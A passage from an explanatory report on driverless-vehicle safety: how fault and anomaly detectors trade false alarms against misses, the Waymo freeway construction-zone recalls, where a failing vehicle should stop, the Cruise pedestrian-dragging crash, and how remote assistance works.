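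Dario and colleagues distinguish two approaches that researchers often treat as one. An out-of-distribution detector examines only the input, before the network processes it. It can detect fog, glare or a dirty lens, and more elaborate versions look for unfamiliar objects. However, a network may interpret an unusual image correctly and still fail on an ordinary one.

The alternative is to look for signs of error in the network itself. One method compares the network's internal activity with the patterns it showed when its answers were correct. Another trains several networks separately and treats disagreement among them as uncertainty. Consistency checks look for impossible sequences, such as a pedestrian who vanishes for one frame and then reappears. These methods test more directly whether the output is wrong, but they can still miss an error that produces the same signals as a correct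 answer. For instance, networks trained on the same flawed examples may all make the same mistake.

Some designs keep a simpler system in reserve. In *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), an anomaly monitor compares incoming data with the training data and, if they differ too much, switches the vehicle from learned perception to a conventional program with fixed rules. The vehicle also records the sensor data so that engineers can improve the system.

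### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

Nearly all of these detectors reduce to a score and a threshold. The detector computes a number *s(x)* for the input *x* and raises an alarm if *s(x)* > *τ*. Two error rates describe its performance:

- The false-alarm rate is P(*s* > *τ* | normal), the probability of an alarm when nothing is wrong.
- The miss rate is P(*s* ≤ *τ* | hazard), the probability of no alarm when something is.

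Raising *τ* reduces false alarms and increases misses. Lowering it does the opposite. Only a better score can improve both.

Dario and colleagues' runway detector, for example, measures four properties of each image: brightness, saturation, the number of edges, and entropy, a measure of how varied the image is. For each property, the researchers fitted a curve to the values in the training images and cut off the extremes at a threshold such as 1%. If *F(b)* is the share of training images darker than brightness *b*, the brightness check can be written as the score *s* = |2*F(b)* − 1|, which is 0 at median brightness and approaches 1 for the darkest and brightest images. With *τ* = 0.99, the check flags the most extreme 1% of training images. The detector rejects an image if any of the four checks flags it, so at this setting it would reject between 1% and 4% of normal images, depending on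 how much the extremes overlap.

If a monitor checks ten camera images a second, a false-alarm rate of 1% gives 360 false alarms an hour. Requiring three flagged images in a row would cut this to about one every 28 hours if the images were independent. But successive images of the same street are nearly identical, so false alarms would be much more frequent than that. Waiting for more images also delays the response to a real hazard.

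Dario and colleagues evaluate monitors with three measures. Safety gain is the share of dangerous images that the monitor correctly rejects, and residual hazard is the share it lets through. Availability cost is the share of safe images it wrongly rejects. On a city street, these wrong rejections make vehicles slow down or stop for no reason.

False alarms become a bigger problem as the fleet grows. Suppose a company has 1,000 vehicles on the road, and each produces one false alarm per 100 hours of driving and meets one real hazard per 10,000 hours. A single vehicle would seem reliable, with one false alarm about every four days of continuous driving. Across the fleet, however, there are 10 false alarms every hour and one real hazard every ten hours. Even if the detector catches every real hazard, about 99% of its alarms are false.

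Suppose engineers raise the threshold, which cuts false alarms by a factor of ten but causes the detector to miss 30% of real hazards. The fleet then has one false alarm an hour and an undetected hazard roughly every 33 hours. Over 90% of alarms are still false.

The better setting depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If *p* is the probability that an alarm is real, responding to it is worthwhile when *p* × (harm from a miss) > (1 − *p*) × (harm from a false alarm). At the original setting there are 100 false alarms for each real one, so responding makes sense only if ignoring a real hazard does more than 100 times as much harm as responding to a false alarm. That is plausible when the hazard is a collision and the response is to slow down briefly. It is much less clear when the response is to stop in a traffic lane or take up a remote assistant's time. The calculation also assumes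 that alarms arrive at a steady rate, which they did not during the San Francisco blackout.

### Language models as monitors

Statistical detectors struggle with scenes in which every object is familiar but the combination is strange. A standard example is a truck carrying traffic lights. A good camera system will correctly recognise the lights, but they are not controlling traffic. Understanding that takes some general knowledge of the world, which language models have.

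*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha et al., 2024) proposes a two-stage design. A fast detector converts each observation into a list of numbers and compares it with a stored collection from normal operation. If the observation scores as unusual, a slower language model, which is idle most of the time, assesses whether the vehicle needs to respond. The planning algorithm also allows for the model's delay, because a fast-moving vehicle could hit an obstacle before the model finishes.

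Later studies tested vision-language models directly on images. In *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues, 2025), a model first described four layers of a scene: the street, the signs and signals, the moving objects, and the weather and light. It then judged from the image and its descriptions whether anything was out of place. This raised recall, the share of abnormal scenes detected, by about 18.5 percentage points over simpler prompts. The researchers then used the method to label nearly 10,000 real driving images and trained a small open model on checked examples. That model detected 90.8% of abnormal scenes and was 93.8% accurate overall.

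These are strong results for still images, but the test set contained as many abnormal scenes as normal ones. Given that balance, the two figures imply that the model wrongly flagged about 3% of normal images. If a vehicle checked just one image a minute, it would have about two false alarms an hour, nearly 200 times the rate in the fleet example.

An unusual scene may not call for an unusual response. For example, a car should keep going when it passes a stop sign printed on a billboard. In *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026) therefore tested whether a model could judge the vehicle's behaviour. They generated short videos of odd situations in which the car reacted either properly or badly. From the early part of each clip, the model predicted whether the car should continue, slow down, stop or wait, then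 compared that prediction with what the car did.

On 235 clips, this method was right 83.0% of the time, compared with 74.5% for the same model judging the whole video in one step. Missed anomalies fell from 51 to 25, but false alarms rose from 9 to 15, so the method flagged 12% of the clips in which the car behaved properly. A variant with hand-marked decision times caught 65 of 70 cases in which the car reacted to something harmless, but only 19 of 40 in which the car ignored a real hazard, which is usually the more dangerous mistake.

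The variant also took a median of 46.9 seconds per clip on a data-centre processor. A car at 30 miles an hour travels more than 600 metres in that time. A monitor this slow could help engineers find mistakes in recordings but could not prevent a crash. Waymo uses vision-language models to help interpret unusual scenes, but it also considers them too slow for real-time control.

Another approach uses the written explanations that some newer driving models produce along with their planned path. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) collected 150 explanations and their matching paths from Alpamayo 1.5, an open Nvidia driving model, running in simulations that Nvidia reconstructed from real drives. They first checked the explanations by hand and found a third unreliable, mostly for citing things that were not there, such as a car ahead that was really in the next lane.

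The planned path contradicted the explanation in 26 of the 100 cases with reliable explanations. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the other 74, so a mismatch is a useful warning sign. The researchers' best automatic monitor detected mismatches with an F1 score between 0.65 and 0.82, depending on which language model judged them, and false alarms were common. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of real cases detected, and 1 is perfect. The monitor also depends on a sound explanation, so it offers little protection when the driving model misreads the scene and plans a path that fits its misreading.

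Monitors, too, can be less reliable on unfamiliar inputs. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) tested several monitors on 300 robot trajectories from a building outside their training data. All of them performed worse, though one that used a list of known failure types held up best.

### Errors that raise no alarm

In a clear example of undetected trouble, Waymo vehicles drove into construction zones on American freeways in 2026. On 11 April, one in Phoenix passed signs closing a ramp and entered a planned construction zone. Five more did the same on 19 April. On 18 May, seven in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into active construction lanes. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives these dates. Waymo filed it to notify NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, that it was recalling 3,871 vehicles.

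A passenger, Elliot Slade, described one of the May incidents in CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. He said the car sped up even though there were construction signs, flashing lights and police in the distance, and that police chased it until it left the highway for a residential neighbourhood.

Most of the detectors described above would not have been triggered. The software was running, so the heartbeats would have arrived on time, and the cars were making good progress. They were on freeways, which were within their design domain, and cones and construction signs are common objects. Waymo has not published its monitors' records from these incidents, so an alarm may have sounded without effect. But a car that accelerates through a construction zone does not appear to have detected that it was in trouble.

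In its filing with NHTSA, Waymo said its vehicles failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Only the first is a detection problem. In the second case, a vehicle may have detected the cones and still judged that driving between them was safer, which better sensors would not fix. A separate recall in May involved a similar gap between detection and response. On faster roads, Waymo's vehicles could detect a flooded lane that might be impassable and still only slow down instead of stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

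In June, Waymo updated its freeway software. The update was meant to help vehicles recognise construction zones better, give those zones more weight against other hazards, and slow down when they detected that they might be in one. Slowing down on suspicion is a sensible use of the threshold trade-off, because an unnecessary slowdown does little harm and the vehicle can therefore tolerate more false alarms. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures in advance, which doesn't require the car to recognise anything. Vehicles began returning to freeways on 25 June.

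The incidents continued, with at least eight vehicles entering closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to a later recall notice cited in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). On 6 November, Waymo released an update to reduce the vehicles' exposure to closed lanes. A few days later, three more vehicles drove into lanes closed off with cones.

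On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses driverless cars in the state, banned Waymo's driverless vehicles from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department cited two events. On 5 November, three Waymo vehicles entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). The next day in San Francisco, another tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). After the ban, Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

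Waymo says the construction-zone incidents involved no collisions or injuries. Its overall crash record is also much better than that of human drivers, with 82% fewer injury-causing crashes over more than 270 million miles, according to the company figure given by Sataua. The vehicles could still have a serious blind spot, because construction closures make up a small part of those miles and construction workers face most of the risk.

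On 19 November, Waymo recalled more than 4,400 vehicles over closed freeway lanes, and it was still working on a remedy the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the DMV's freeway ban will stay until Waymo provides evidence that its vehicles can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

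## What should the machine do when it cannot carry on, and where should it stop?

Once a vehicle detects a fault, its options depend on which parts still work. A car with one dead camera can usually steer to the kerb, while a car with no steering can only slow down, heading in roughly the same direction as before. Designers therefore have to decide in advance which faults the car must cope with, and duplicate the parts it would need to get out of the way.

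### What still works after a fault

To leave a traffic lane, a driverless vehicle needs electrical power, brakes, steering and a computer to direct them. In an ordinary car, the driver is part of the backup, because a person can still brake and steer by pushing and turning harder if the power assistance fails. A robotaxi has nobody to do that, so a typical level 4 design includes a second power supply on a separate circuit, a second unit that can apply the brakes, a steering motor with two sets of windings and electronics, and a second computer.

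| Fault | What usually remains | Best realistic outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main computer stops | Second computer, power, brakes, steering | The end of a stopping path planned earlier, such as the shoulder |
| One power supply fails | The other supply and the parts connected to it | The shoulder or a nearby parking place |
| One brake unit fails | The other unit, often with less force | The same, at lower speed |
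| All steering fails | Brakes | A stop in the lane, or partly out of it on a bend |
| A long-range sensor fails | Shorter-range sensors | Possibly the destination, more slowly |
| Remote connection drops | Everything on board | The destination, unless the vehicle needs advice |

Duplication does not help if one defect disables both copies. Kröger and Brettin take this lesson from nuclear power, where adding identical backup generators does not make total failure extremely unlikely, so plants need diesel generators of different designs. Likewise, two car computers running the same software will misread the same scene in the same way.

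Kröger and Brettin also worked through five kinds of trouble, including the loss of the internal power supply, in brainstorming sessions with up to eight specialists. They asked a series of yes-or-no questions about what would still work and followed each branch to its end. In most cases, the vehicle could safely begin and complete a minimal risk manoeuvre. In some, it would have kept driving in a way that broke traffic rules or exceeded its own design limits. These results are based on expert judgement and don't include probabilities, so they show that such sequences are possible but not how common they are.

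After a partial fault, the best response may be to keep driving more slowly. In their 2026 paper on remotely operated vehicles, Brettin and colleagues describe an earlier proposal for a "restricted operational domain", a smaller set of conditions in which a damaged vehicle can still drive safely. One example is a sensor failure that shortens the distance at which the car can detect obstacles. The car must be able to stop within that distance, *d*, so its speed *v* has to satisfy

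*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) ≤ *d*,

where *t* is its reaction time and *a* its deceleration. Suppose the car reacts in half a second and brakes at 3.4 metres per second squared, which is firm but not extreme. With a range of 150 metres, it can travel at up to about 109 km/h (68 mph). If the range falls to 50 metres, the limit drops to about 60 km/h (38 mph). The car would have to leave the motorway, but it could finish a trip on city streets.

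### A complex driver with a simple backup

The software that drives a robotaxi is too complex for anyone to prove correct. The computer scientist Lui Sha proposed a way around this problem in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). In his Simplex design, a complex controller does the everyday work while a much simpler one stands by to take over. Safety depends only on the simple controller and the logic that switches to it. One of Sha's examples was the Boeing 777, which backed up its new flight-control software with the older, well-understood control rules of the 747.

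In a car, a Simplex design could repeat the following cycle several times a second:

1. The primary driver, which may contain large neural networks, proposes the next short piece of the route.
2. The backup plans a stopping path that begins where that piece would end.
3. A checker tests whether the stopping path is free of obstacles, whether the backup brakes and steering could follow it, and whether it ends somewhere acceptable.
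4. If the path passes, the car drives the proposed piece and stores the new stopping path. If it fails, the car rejects the proposal and follows the stopping path it stored in the previous cycle.

Let *R* be the set of all situations from which the backup can bring the car to an acceptable stop, and let *f(x, u)* be the situation that results when the car takes action *u* in situation *x*. The checker accepts the primary driver's proposed action only if *f(x, u)* is in *R*, so a car that starts in *R* never leaves it, however badly the primary driver performs. This guarantee depends on how accurately the engineers have described *R*, which requires assumptions about what pedestrians and other drivers will do in the next few seconds.

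Control also switches to the backup when the primary driver stops sending output or when a runtime monitor detects an internal fault. The stopping path must be planned before then, because the fault may also leave the car unable to plan. If the main computer fails and the only full picture of the street is lost, a simple backup can only follow a stored path. Planning also takes time, and a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres in a second. But a stored path can soon go out of date, for example if a child steps into it, so the Safe Halt system mentioned earlier has its own obstacle detection.

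The rule also restricts normal driving. For instance, a car should not drive onto tram tracks until there is room for it on the far side, because it would otherwise have no acceptable place to stop.

Researchers at the Technical University of Munich developed a similar idea for remote driving. In their "free corridor" method, the remote driver's screen shows the path the car would follow if the connection dropped, and the driver must keep that path clear. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (Brettin, Braun and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody has settled how long the corridor should be. A long corridor may force the driver to crawl through narrow streets to keep it clear, while a short one means the car must brake almost as hard as it can, and the vehicle behind may hit it.

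Engineers also disagree about whether the backup should be a separate system. The 2026 paper by Brettin and colleagues proposes a dedicated system whose only task is to reach a minimal risk condition. It contrasts this with ISO 23793-1, an international standard for minimal risk manoeuvres, which makes the manoeuvre a function of the automated driving system and rules out a dedicated system. A built-in function has access to the best sensors and maps, but a separate system is more likely to keep working when the main one fails. The standard is intended for manufacturers, test laboratories and regulators, and does not cover design under the electronics safety standard ISO 26262 (ISO, 2024).

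### Comparing the places to stop

A vehicle in trouble has roughly five options. From most to least desirable in ordinary circumstances, it can carry on at reduced capability, drive to a parking place, stop on the shoulder or at the kerb, slow gently to a stop in its lane, or brake hard at once. Industry groups have long recognised that the right choice varies. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), for example, based the vehicle's behaviour on its surroundings and condition.

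The ISO 23793 standards divide stops into those in the lane and those on the shoulder. Part 2, which was still a draft when Kröger and Brettin reviewed it, sets minimum requirements and test procedures for the whole shoulder-stop manoeuvre. A shoulder stop is harder to perform than a lane stop because the vehicle has to find a free space, check the lanes it must cross, and steer as well as brake.

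A simple estimate of expected harm can help to compare the options:

*H* = *M* + *rT* + *cT*

*M* is the risk while the vehicle moves to its stopping place, *r* is the risk of a crash for each minute it stands there, *c* is the harm per minute to the people it blocks, and *T* is the number of minutes until it leaves. The table applies this to a city street and to an elevated highway with a shoulder. The numbers are illustrative. One point is a one-in-a-million chance of a serious injury, with other people's delays converted to the same scale. The totals assume that a stopped vehicle stays for 30 minutes.

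| Option (illustrative numbers) | Street: *M* | Street: *r* + *c* | Street: total | Highway: *M* | Highway: *r* + *c* | Highway: total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carry on slowly to the destination | 40 | – | 40 | 250 | – | 250 |
| Reach a parking place | 20 | 0.1 + 0 | 23 | 60 | 0.1 + 0 | 63 |
| Stop on the shoulder or at the kerb | 5 | 0.5 + 0.2 | 26 | 15 | 3 + 0.5 | 120 |
| Slow gently and stop in lane | 2 | 2 + 5 | 212 | 10 | 40 + 20 | 1,810 |
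| Brake hard at once | 30 | 2 + 5 | 240 | 100 | 40 + 20 | 1,900 |

The length of the stop matters most. On the street, stopping in the lane does less harm than pulling over if the car leaves again within about 29 seconds, because pulling over carries a small risk. A robotaxi can therefore reasonably pause in its lane if a remote assistant normally answers in a few seconds, but not when the wait grows to several minutes, as it did in the San Francisco blackout.

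On the highway, the equivalent limit is about five seconds. Even without a shoulder, a half-hour stop in the lane is the better choice only if driving slowly to the next exit is more than about 30 times as risky as the table assumes. Some of the Baidu robotaxis in Wuhan stopped in the middle lanes of elevated ring roads. Unless a fault had left them unable to move, that was close to the worst option in the table.

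The estimate of *M* is the least reliable part of the calculation, because the fault may have damaged the equipment the vehicle needs to make it. A car that has lost its side sensors cannot detect whether the next lane is clear. If crossing that lane without them carried a risk of 3,000 points, stopping in its current lane would be the right decision even on the highway.

The harm from blocking others is also hard to estimate. It grows faster than the length of the delay because more vehicles join the queue, and one ambulance in the queue can matter more than everything else. Some developers' criteria account for blocked traffic in some form. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, which proposes 12 criteria for deciding whether a driverless system is ready for release, lists "impeded progress" separately from predicted collision risk.

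Pulling over does not always clear the road. During severe weather in Austin in 2024, several robotaxis pulled over as a precaution and partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. In *When Stopping Fails*, Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) list this case among 11 incidents taken from news reports, hearings and official documents. They argue that the usual fallback assumes other traffic can adapt to a stationary vehicle. The incidents support the view that this assumption sometimes fails, but they cannot show how often without a count of uneventful stops.

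Kröger and Brettin draw a stricter conclusion from the same problem. They suggest that a vehicle should probably not drive on a stretch of road if the only stop it could reach there would leave it at unacceptable risk, even if it can handle the road when nothing is wrong. A robotaxi company would then choose routes partly by where a broken car could go. This could exclude long bridges and elevated roads without shoulders, or at least require more backup equipment for driving on them.

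### Braking at once after a lost connection

Braking in a straight line is the simplest fallback to build, and it may be the only one available to a remotely driven car with no automated driving system. Brettin and colleagues tested how it would affect the driver behind.

Researchers used drone recordings of a straight city street with a 50 km/h speed limit and picked out every moment when one vehicle was clearly following another. This gave them about 186,000 starting scenes with real speeds and gaps. For each scene, they simulated what would happen if the vehicle in front were remotely driven, lost its connection and braked to a standstill at 3.41 metres per second squared, and checked whether the vehicle behind would hit it.

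The driver behind reacted after a fixed delay. In one version of the simulation, the driver then braked at a constant 3.41 metres per second squared. In the other, the driver followed the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula from traffic research that adjusts a car's speed to the vehicle ahead and often results in gentler braking. The researchers then repeated the simulation with the front vehicle braking half as hard.

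| Follower's reaction time | Collisions, firm braking (constant / Intelligent Driver Model) | Collisions, half as hard (constant / Intelligent Driver Model) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 s | 8% / 9% | 1% / 1% |
| 1.5 s | 27% / 47% | 6% / 7% |
| 2.0 s | 49% / 73% | 19% / 35% |
| 2.5 s | 65% / 86% | 37% / 83% |

A short calculation shows why the rates rise so steeply. If both cars travel at the same speed and brake equally hard, the follower needs a gap of at least its speed multiplied by its reaction time. At 50 km/h and two seconds, that is 28 metres, and many city drivers leave less. If the car in front brakes half as hard and the follower brakes firmly, about 7 metres is enough, but the car in front then needs 57 metres to stop instead of 28. Without working steering, it may leave its lane or hit something ahead in that distance, a danger the study did not simulate.

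These percentages count only scenes in which a car is already following, and the researchers did not model how often connections fail, so they are not crash rates for real traffic. Consecutive video frames of the same two cars are almost identical, so the 186,000 scenes contain far fewer independent situations. The simulated followers could not swerve and had no automatic emergency braking, which many newer cars have. The 2.5-second reaction time, from American road-design guidance, is also deliberately cautious.

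Even so, the study supports its main conclusion that designers cannot assume straight-line braking is safe on a city street just because speeds are low. At a reaction time of one second, collisions remained at about 10% when both vehicles braked much harder, at 6.5 metres per second squared. The danger is greater than in ordinary sudden braking because the driver behind sees no red light, pedestrian or other reason to expect a stop. Injuries are likely to be worse if the following vehicle is a truck.

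The study also applies to robotaxis whose last-resort function is to brake in a straight line.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

Pulling over is usually better than stopping in a lane, but only if the vehicle has correctly detected what is around and underneath it. On 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco stopped after hitting a pedestrian, then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet.

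Cruise commissioned an outside investigation, in which the engineering firm Exponent analysed the technical causes. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines Exponent's findings with those of the investigation's lawyers in one timeline. The times below are measured from when the robotaxi hit the pedestrian.

- **−2.9 seconds:** A human-driven Nissan in the next lane hit the pedestrian at 21.7 mph. The robotaxi was driving beside it, and its camera recorded the collision.
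- **−0.78 seconds:** The pedestrian entered the robotaxi's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of it. Immediate braking would have avoided any contact, but the car sped up slightly.
- **0 seconds:** The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph. Its collision detector wrongly classified the event as a side impact.
- **0.23 seconds:** The left front wheel ran over her.
- **1.78 seconds:** The car came to a stop.
- **1.83 seconds:** It began moving again to pull over, dragging her at up to 7.7 mph.
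- **Within 5 seconds:** Remote staff connected and saw that the car was already pulling over.
- **5.8 seconds:** The car detected that a wheel was slipping, which her legs had caused, and began slowing to a stop.
- **8.8 seconds:** It came to rest.

The pedestrian survived with severe injuries. Without the wheel slip, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so in ISO 26262 terms there was no fault to tolerate. The car carried out the manoeuvre its designers had intended, but it had misread the scene. The software had lost track of the pedestrian, partly because the car's own body hid her from the lidar, although a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. A mapping error also contributed to the decision to move. Exponent acknowledges that an attentive human driver would have noticed some kind of impact and investigated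 before driving on.

The expected-harm comparison would have favoured the wrong action for the same reason. The software had not registered a person under the car, so *M* would have looked small when it was very large. A separate checker might not have helped either. If it relied on the same tracking software, the path to the kerb would have appeared clear.

Waiting would have caused very little delay, since the remote staff were connected within five seconds. Koopman recommends that a vehicle wait briefly for remote assistance after any collision it detects, and that it not move until the position of every nearby pedestrian is unambiguous, including anyone who might be underneath. A follow-up article, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), argues that waiting for remote confirmation could have prevented the dragging. The advice to wait is sound for collisions,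 which are rare, but if vehicles followed it in every uncertain situation, they would create the kind of queue that overwhelmed Waymo's assistants in December 2025.

Koopman also suggests that public criticism may have influenced the design. Robotaxis had repeatedly blocked streets in San Francisco, and in August 2023 about ten of them stopped at once in the North Beach neighbourhood. Such criticism gives a company a reason to make its cars clear the lane quickly. The explanation is plausible, but Koopman presents it as conjecture.

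Tandon and colleagues describe what appears to be the same crash and attribute the additional harm to the car's sudden stop. But the timeline suggests that the harm came from the car moving off again, because the dragging began only then.

Of the two investigation reports, Exponent's is heavily redacted, and Koopman advises readers to assume that both present Cruise as favourably as possible. Cruise had not told regulators plainly about the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, and in November Cruise recalled 950 vehicles.

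### Does a stop in a traffic lane count?

J3016 does not specify where a vehicle must stop to reach a minimal risk condition. The details may vary with the failure, the operational design domain and the conditions at the time. Smith has campaigned for years to add a minimum standard to the definition.

Smith made the full argument in an essay published by the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School (Stanford CIS, 2022). The essay splits the term into an "attainable" and an "expected" condition. The attainable condition is the best state the vehicle can reach given everything that is wrong, including any defects in its automated driving system. The expected condition is the state that a working driving system should reach in the same vehicle and surroundings. Smith's floor for the expected condition is a stop outside any active traffic lane, unless the rest of the vehicle or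 the environment prevents it.

In Smith's first example, a car's driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic. Stopping in the lane meets the standard because no driver could reach the shoulder. The same is true if a blizzard or a crash makes a narrow road impassable. But if the car hits a deer and loses the sensors it needs to find a clear path to the shoulder, stopping in the lane may be the best it can do, yet it does not meet the standard, because the vehicle could still have reached the shoulder with a working driving system. Smith would call this a failure, though not necessarily a blameworthy one.

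Smith's strongest argument is about the difference between levels 3 and 4. Level 4 requires a system to reach a minimal risk condition. If that condition is simply whatever the system can manage, then any system that reliably stops the car qualifies, even one that always stops in its lane, and level 3 has no distinct meaning. After the San Francisco blackout, Smith applied this argument to Waymo. If its vehicles merely pause in an active lane where a human driver would not, he argues, level 3 is arguably the right label. But level 3 relies on a person to take over, and Waymo's service has nobody on board to do so.

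The essay concedes that the line between the driving system and the rest of the vehicle is hard to draw. A brake actuator, for instance, might belong to either. The line will become less clear as more manufacturers build vehicles specifically for automation.

Smith's proposal appears to have drawn no direct published reply, but work on the United Nations regulation shows the case for flexibility. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal that the regulation should state when a vehicle must reach the condition but not how or where, because the process will vary with the situation and with what the system can do. The examples of acceptable end states range from stopping in the lane to driving to the nearest parking spot. *Minimal risk condition* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, similarly makes the form of the stop depend heavily on the operational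 design domain. Its definition is also broader, since the stop should reduce the risk of "a collision or other loss".

There is also a good safety argument for flexibility. A rule that treats stopping in a lane as a failure could encourage companies to make damaged cars move when they should stay still, as the Cruise car should have. Smith's wording already allows for this, because a person trapped under the car is a condition of the environment that prevents it from moving. But the exception would help only if the software detected the person. Regulators can also address obstruction separately, and the GlobalAutoRegs listing of the UN drafts includes guidance on "unreasonable disruption" of traffic.

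SAE, which publishes J3016, takes a position between the two. Its *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal to the UN group in April, says that every automated driving feature must aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules after leaving its domain. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a second proposal from the same day, notes that the regulation does not define an "unsafe stop location" or require companies to report when a vehicle stops in one. Without a definition or reports, regulators would struggle to tell whether vehicles were meeting that aim.

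The UN group has also put off part of the question until its next phase of work. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), its experts recommended removing an explanation of how fallbacks would differ between two classes of driving feature, because the group had not fully explored the matter. Meanwhile, UN News (2026) reports that the regulation requires automated vehicles to perform at least as well as a competent human driver. A regulator could use that requirement to object to a pause that no competent driver would make, which is close to Smith's test.

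China has gone further. According to GlobalAutoRegs, its mandatory standard, published on 30 July 2026, requires a level 3 system to try to stop at the roadside, without obstructing traffic, if the user does not take over. The system may stop in the lane only if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe to reach. This is close to Smith's floor, but it appears to excuse failures of the driving system itself, so the car that hit the deer would probably comply. The standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027.

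J3016 itself has not changed. SAE International still lists the April 2021 edition, which sets no minimum for how much a stop must reduce risk. Smith expects that its term "minimal risk condition" may soon become "mitigated risk condition", the wording the UN drafts already use, and regrets the change. The new name does not imply that the remaining risk is as low as possible, but it also makes it easier to accept any stop that reduces the risk, however slightly.

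## When should the machine ask a person for help, and what can that person do?

A robotaxi that pauses in its lane does little harm if a remote assistant gives it the right answer within seconds. Most of the public detail about remote assistance comes from letters that seven American companies, including the driverless truck operator Aurora (2026), sent to Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026, after he asked about their remote staff. The companies were writing to a critic, and all seven refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

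### One request from start to finish

Suppose a Waymo vehicle cannot tell which lane a row of cones closes and sends a question to the company's remote staff. Waymo's system assigns the question to an available assistant certified for that type of request, who studies the scene and sends an answer. The vehicle checks the answer against its current sensor data, then acts on it or rejects it, and the assistant becomes available again. Waymo wrote in its letter to Markey that this takes "a matter of seconds" on average.

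In the simplest cases, the assistant confirms a fact, such as whether a bus has its warning lights on. The assistant can also tell the vehicle which lane is closed or ask it to use a particular lane. In the most complex cases, the assistant proposes a whole path, according to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024). At Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, a technician can draw a new route around a construction zone with a computer mouse, according to a New York Times passage quoted in NextDraft's *Me and My RC*. Motional's vehicles send their own plan with the request for help. The person can approve it quickly, perhaps too quickly, or suggest another, such as two lane changes in a row to get around a blocked pickup area.

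All seven companies assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. In Waymo's example, an assistant suggested a route, but the vehicle waited because a cyclist was about to cross the path. When the road was clear, the vehicle backed up to make space, the assistant proposed merging again, and the vehicle merged.

While it waits for help, the vehicle remains responsible for driving and keeps reassessing the scene. Motional's vehicles typically stop or slow to a very low speed before they request help. If nobody answers an Aurora truck's request, the truck should perform a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. These descriptions cover how the systems should work. During the San Francisco blackout, some Waymo vehicles waited at junctions for a response.

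### Which questions are worth asking

Remote assistance is too slow for emergencies. A car at 30 miles an hour travels 40 metres in three seconds, so the software on board has to avoid collisions itself. After a crash, a Waymo vehicle should alert remote staff in about 100 milliseconds so that they can confirm the collision, but it is designed to pull over without waiting for their confirmation. After a Cruise vehicle dragged a pedestrian, however, Koopman recommended that vehicles involved in a crash wait for a person before moving.

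For less urgent questions, the vehicle has to weigh the value of an answer against the harm of waiting. Let *p* be the probability that the software's own best guess is wrong, *q* the probability that the assistant's answer is wrong, *L* the harm a wrong decision would do, *k* the harm per minute of standing still, and *T* the wait in minutes. Asking is worthwhile when

(*p* − *q*)*L* > *kT*.

In the illustrative figures used earlier for a city street, a car stopped in its lane does 7 points of harm a minute, where one point is a one-in-a-million chance of a serious injury. Suppose a wrong decision does 1,000 points of harm, and the software is wrong 1% of the time and the assistant 0.2%. Asking the assistant then prevents 8 points of harm on average, which justifies a wait of up to 69 seconds. A five-minute wait would do 35 points of harm, so the vehicle would do better to act on the software's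 decision or to wait somewhere out of the way.

Waymo's vehicles also send questions even when the software could confidently proceed, which the company calls "a helpful safety redundancy". That makes sense while answers arrive in seconds, but each such question occupies an assistant whom another vehicle may need. The rule also requires a good estimate of *p*, but neural networks are often overconfident.

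### Remote driving and delay

A remote driver reacts to slightly delayed video, and the command to steer or brake takes time to reach the car. If the video takes *t*₁ seconds to arrive and the command takes *t*₂, these delays add *v*(*t*₁ + *t*₂) metres to the distance a car at speed *v* travels during the driver's reaction time.

Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to those abroad. Motional's is 300 milliseconds from the vehicle to the person and 80 in the other direction. Neither company lets its staff drive remotely, but a remote driver using similar connections would face similar delays.

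| Delay in both directions | 2 mph | 10 mph | 30 mph | 65 mph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 ms (150 each way) | 0.3 m | 1.3 m | 4.0 m | 8.7 m |
| 380 ms (300 + 80) | 0.3 m | 1.7 m | 5.1 m | 11.0 m |
| 500 ms (250 each way) | 0.4 m | 2.2 m | 6.7 m | 14.5 m |

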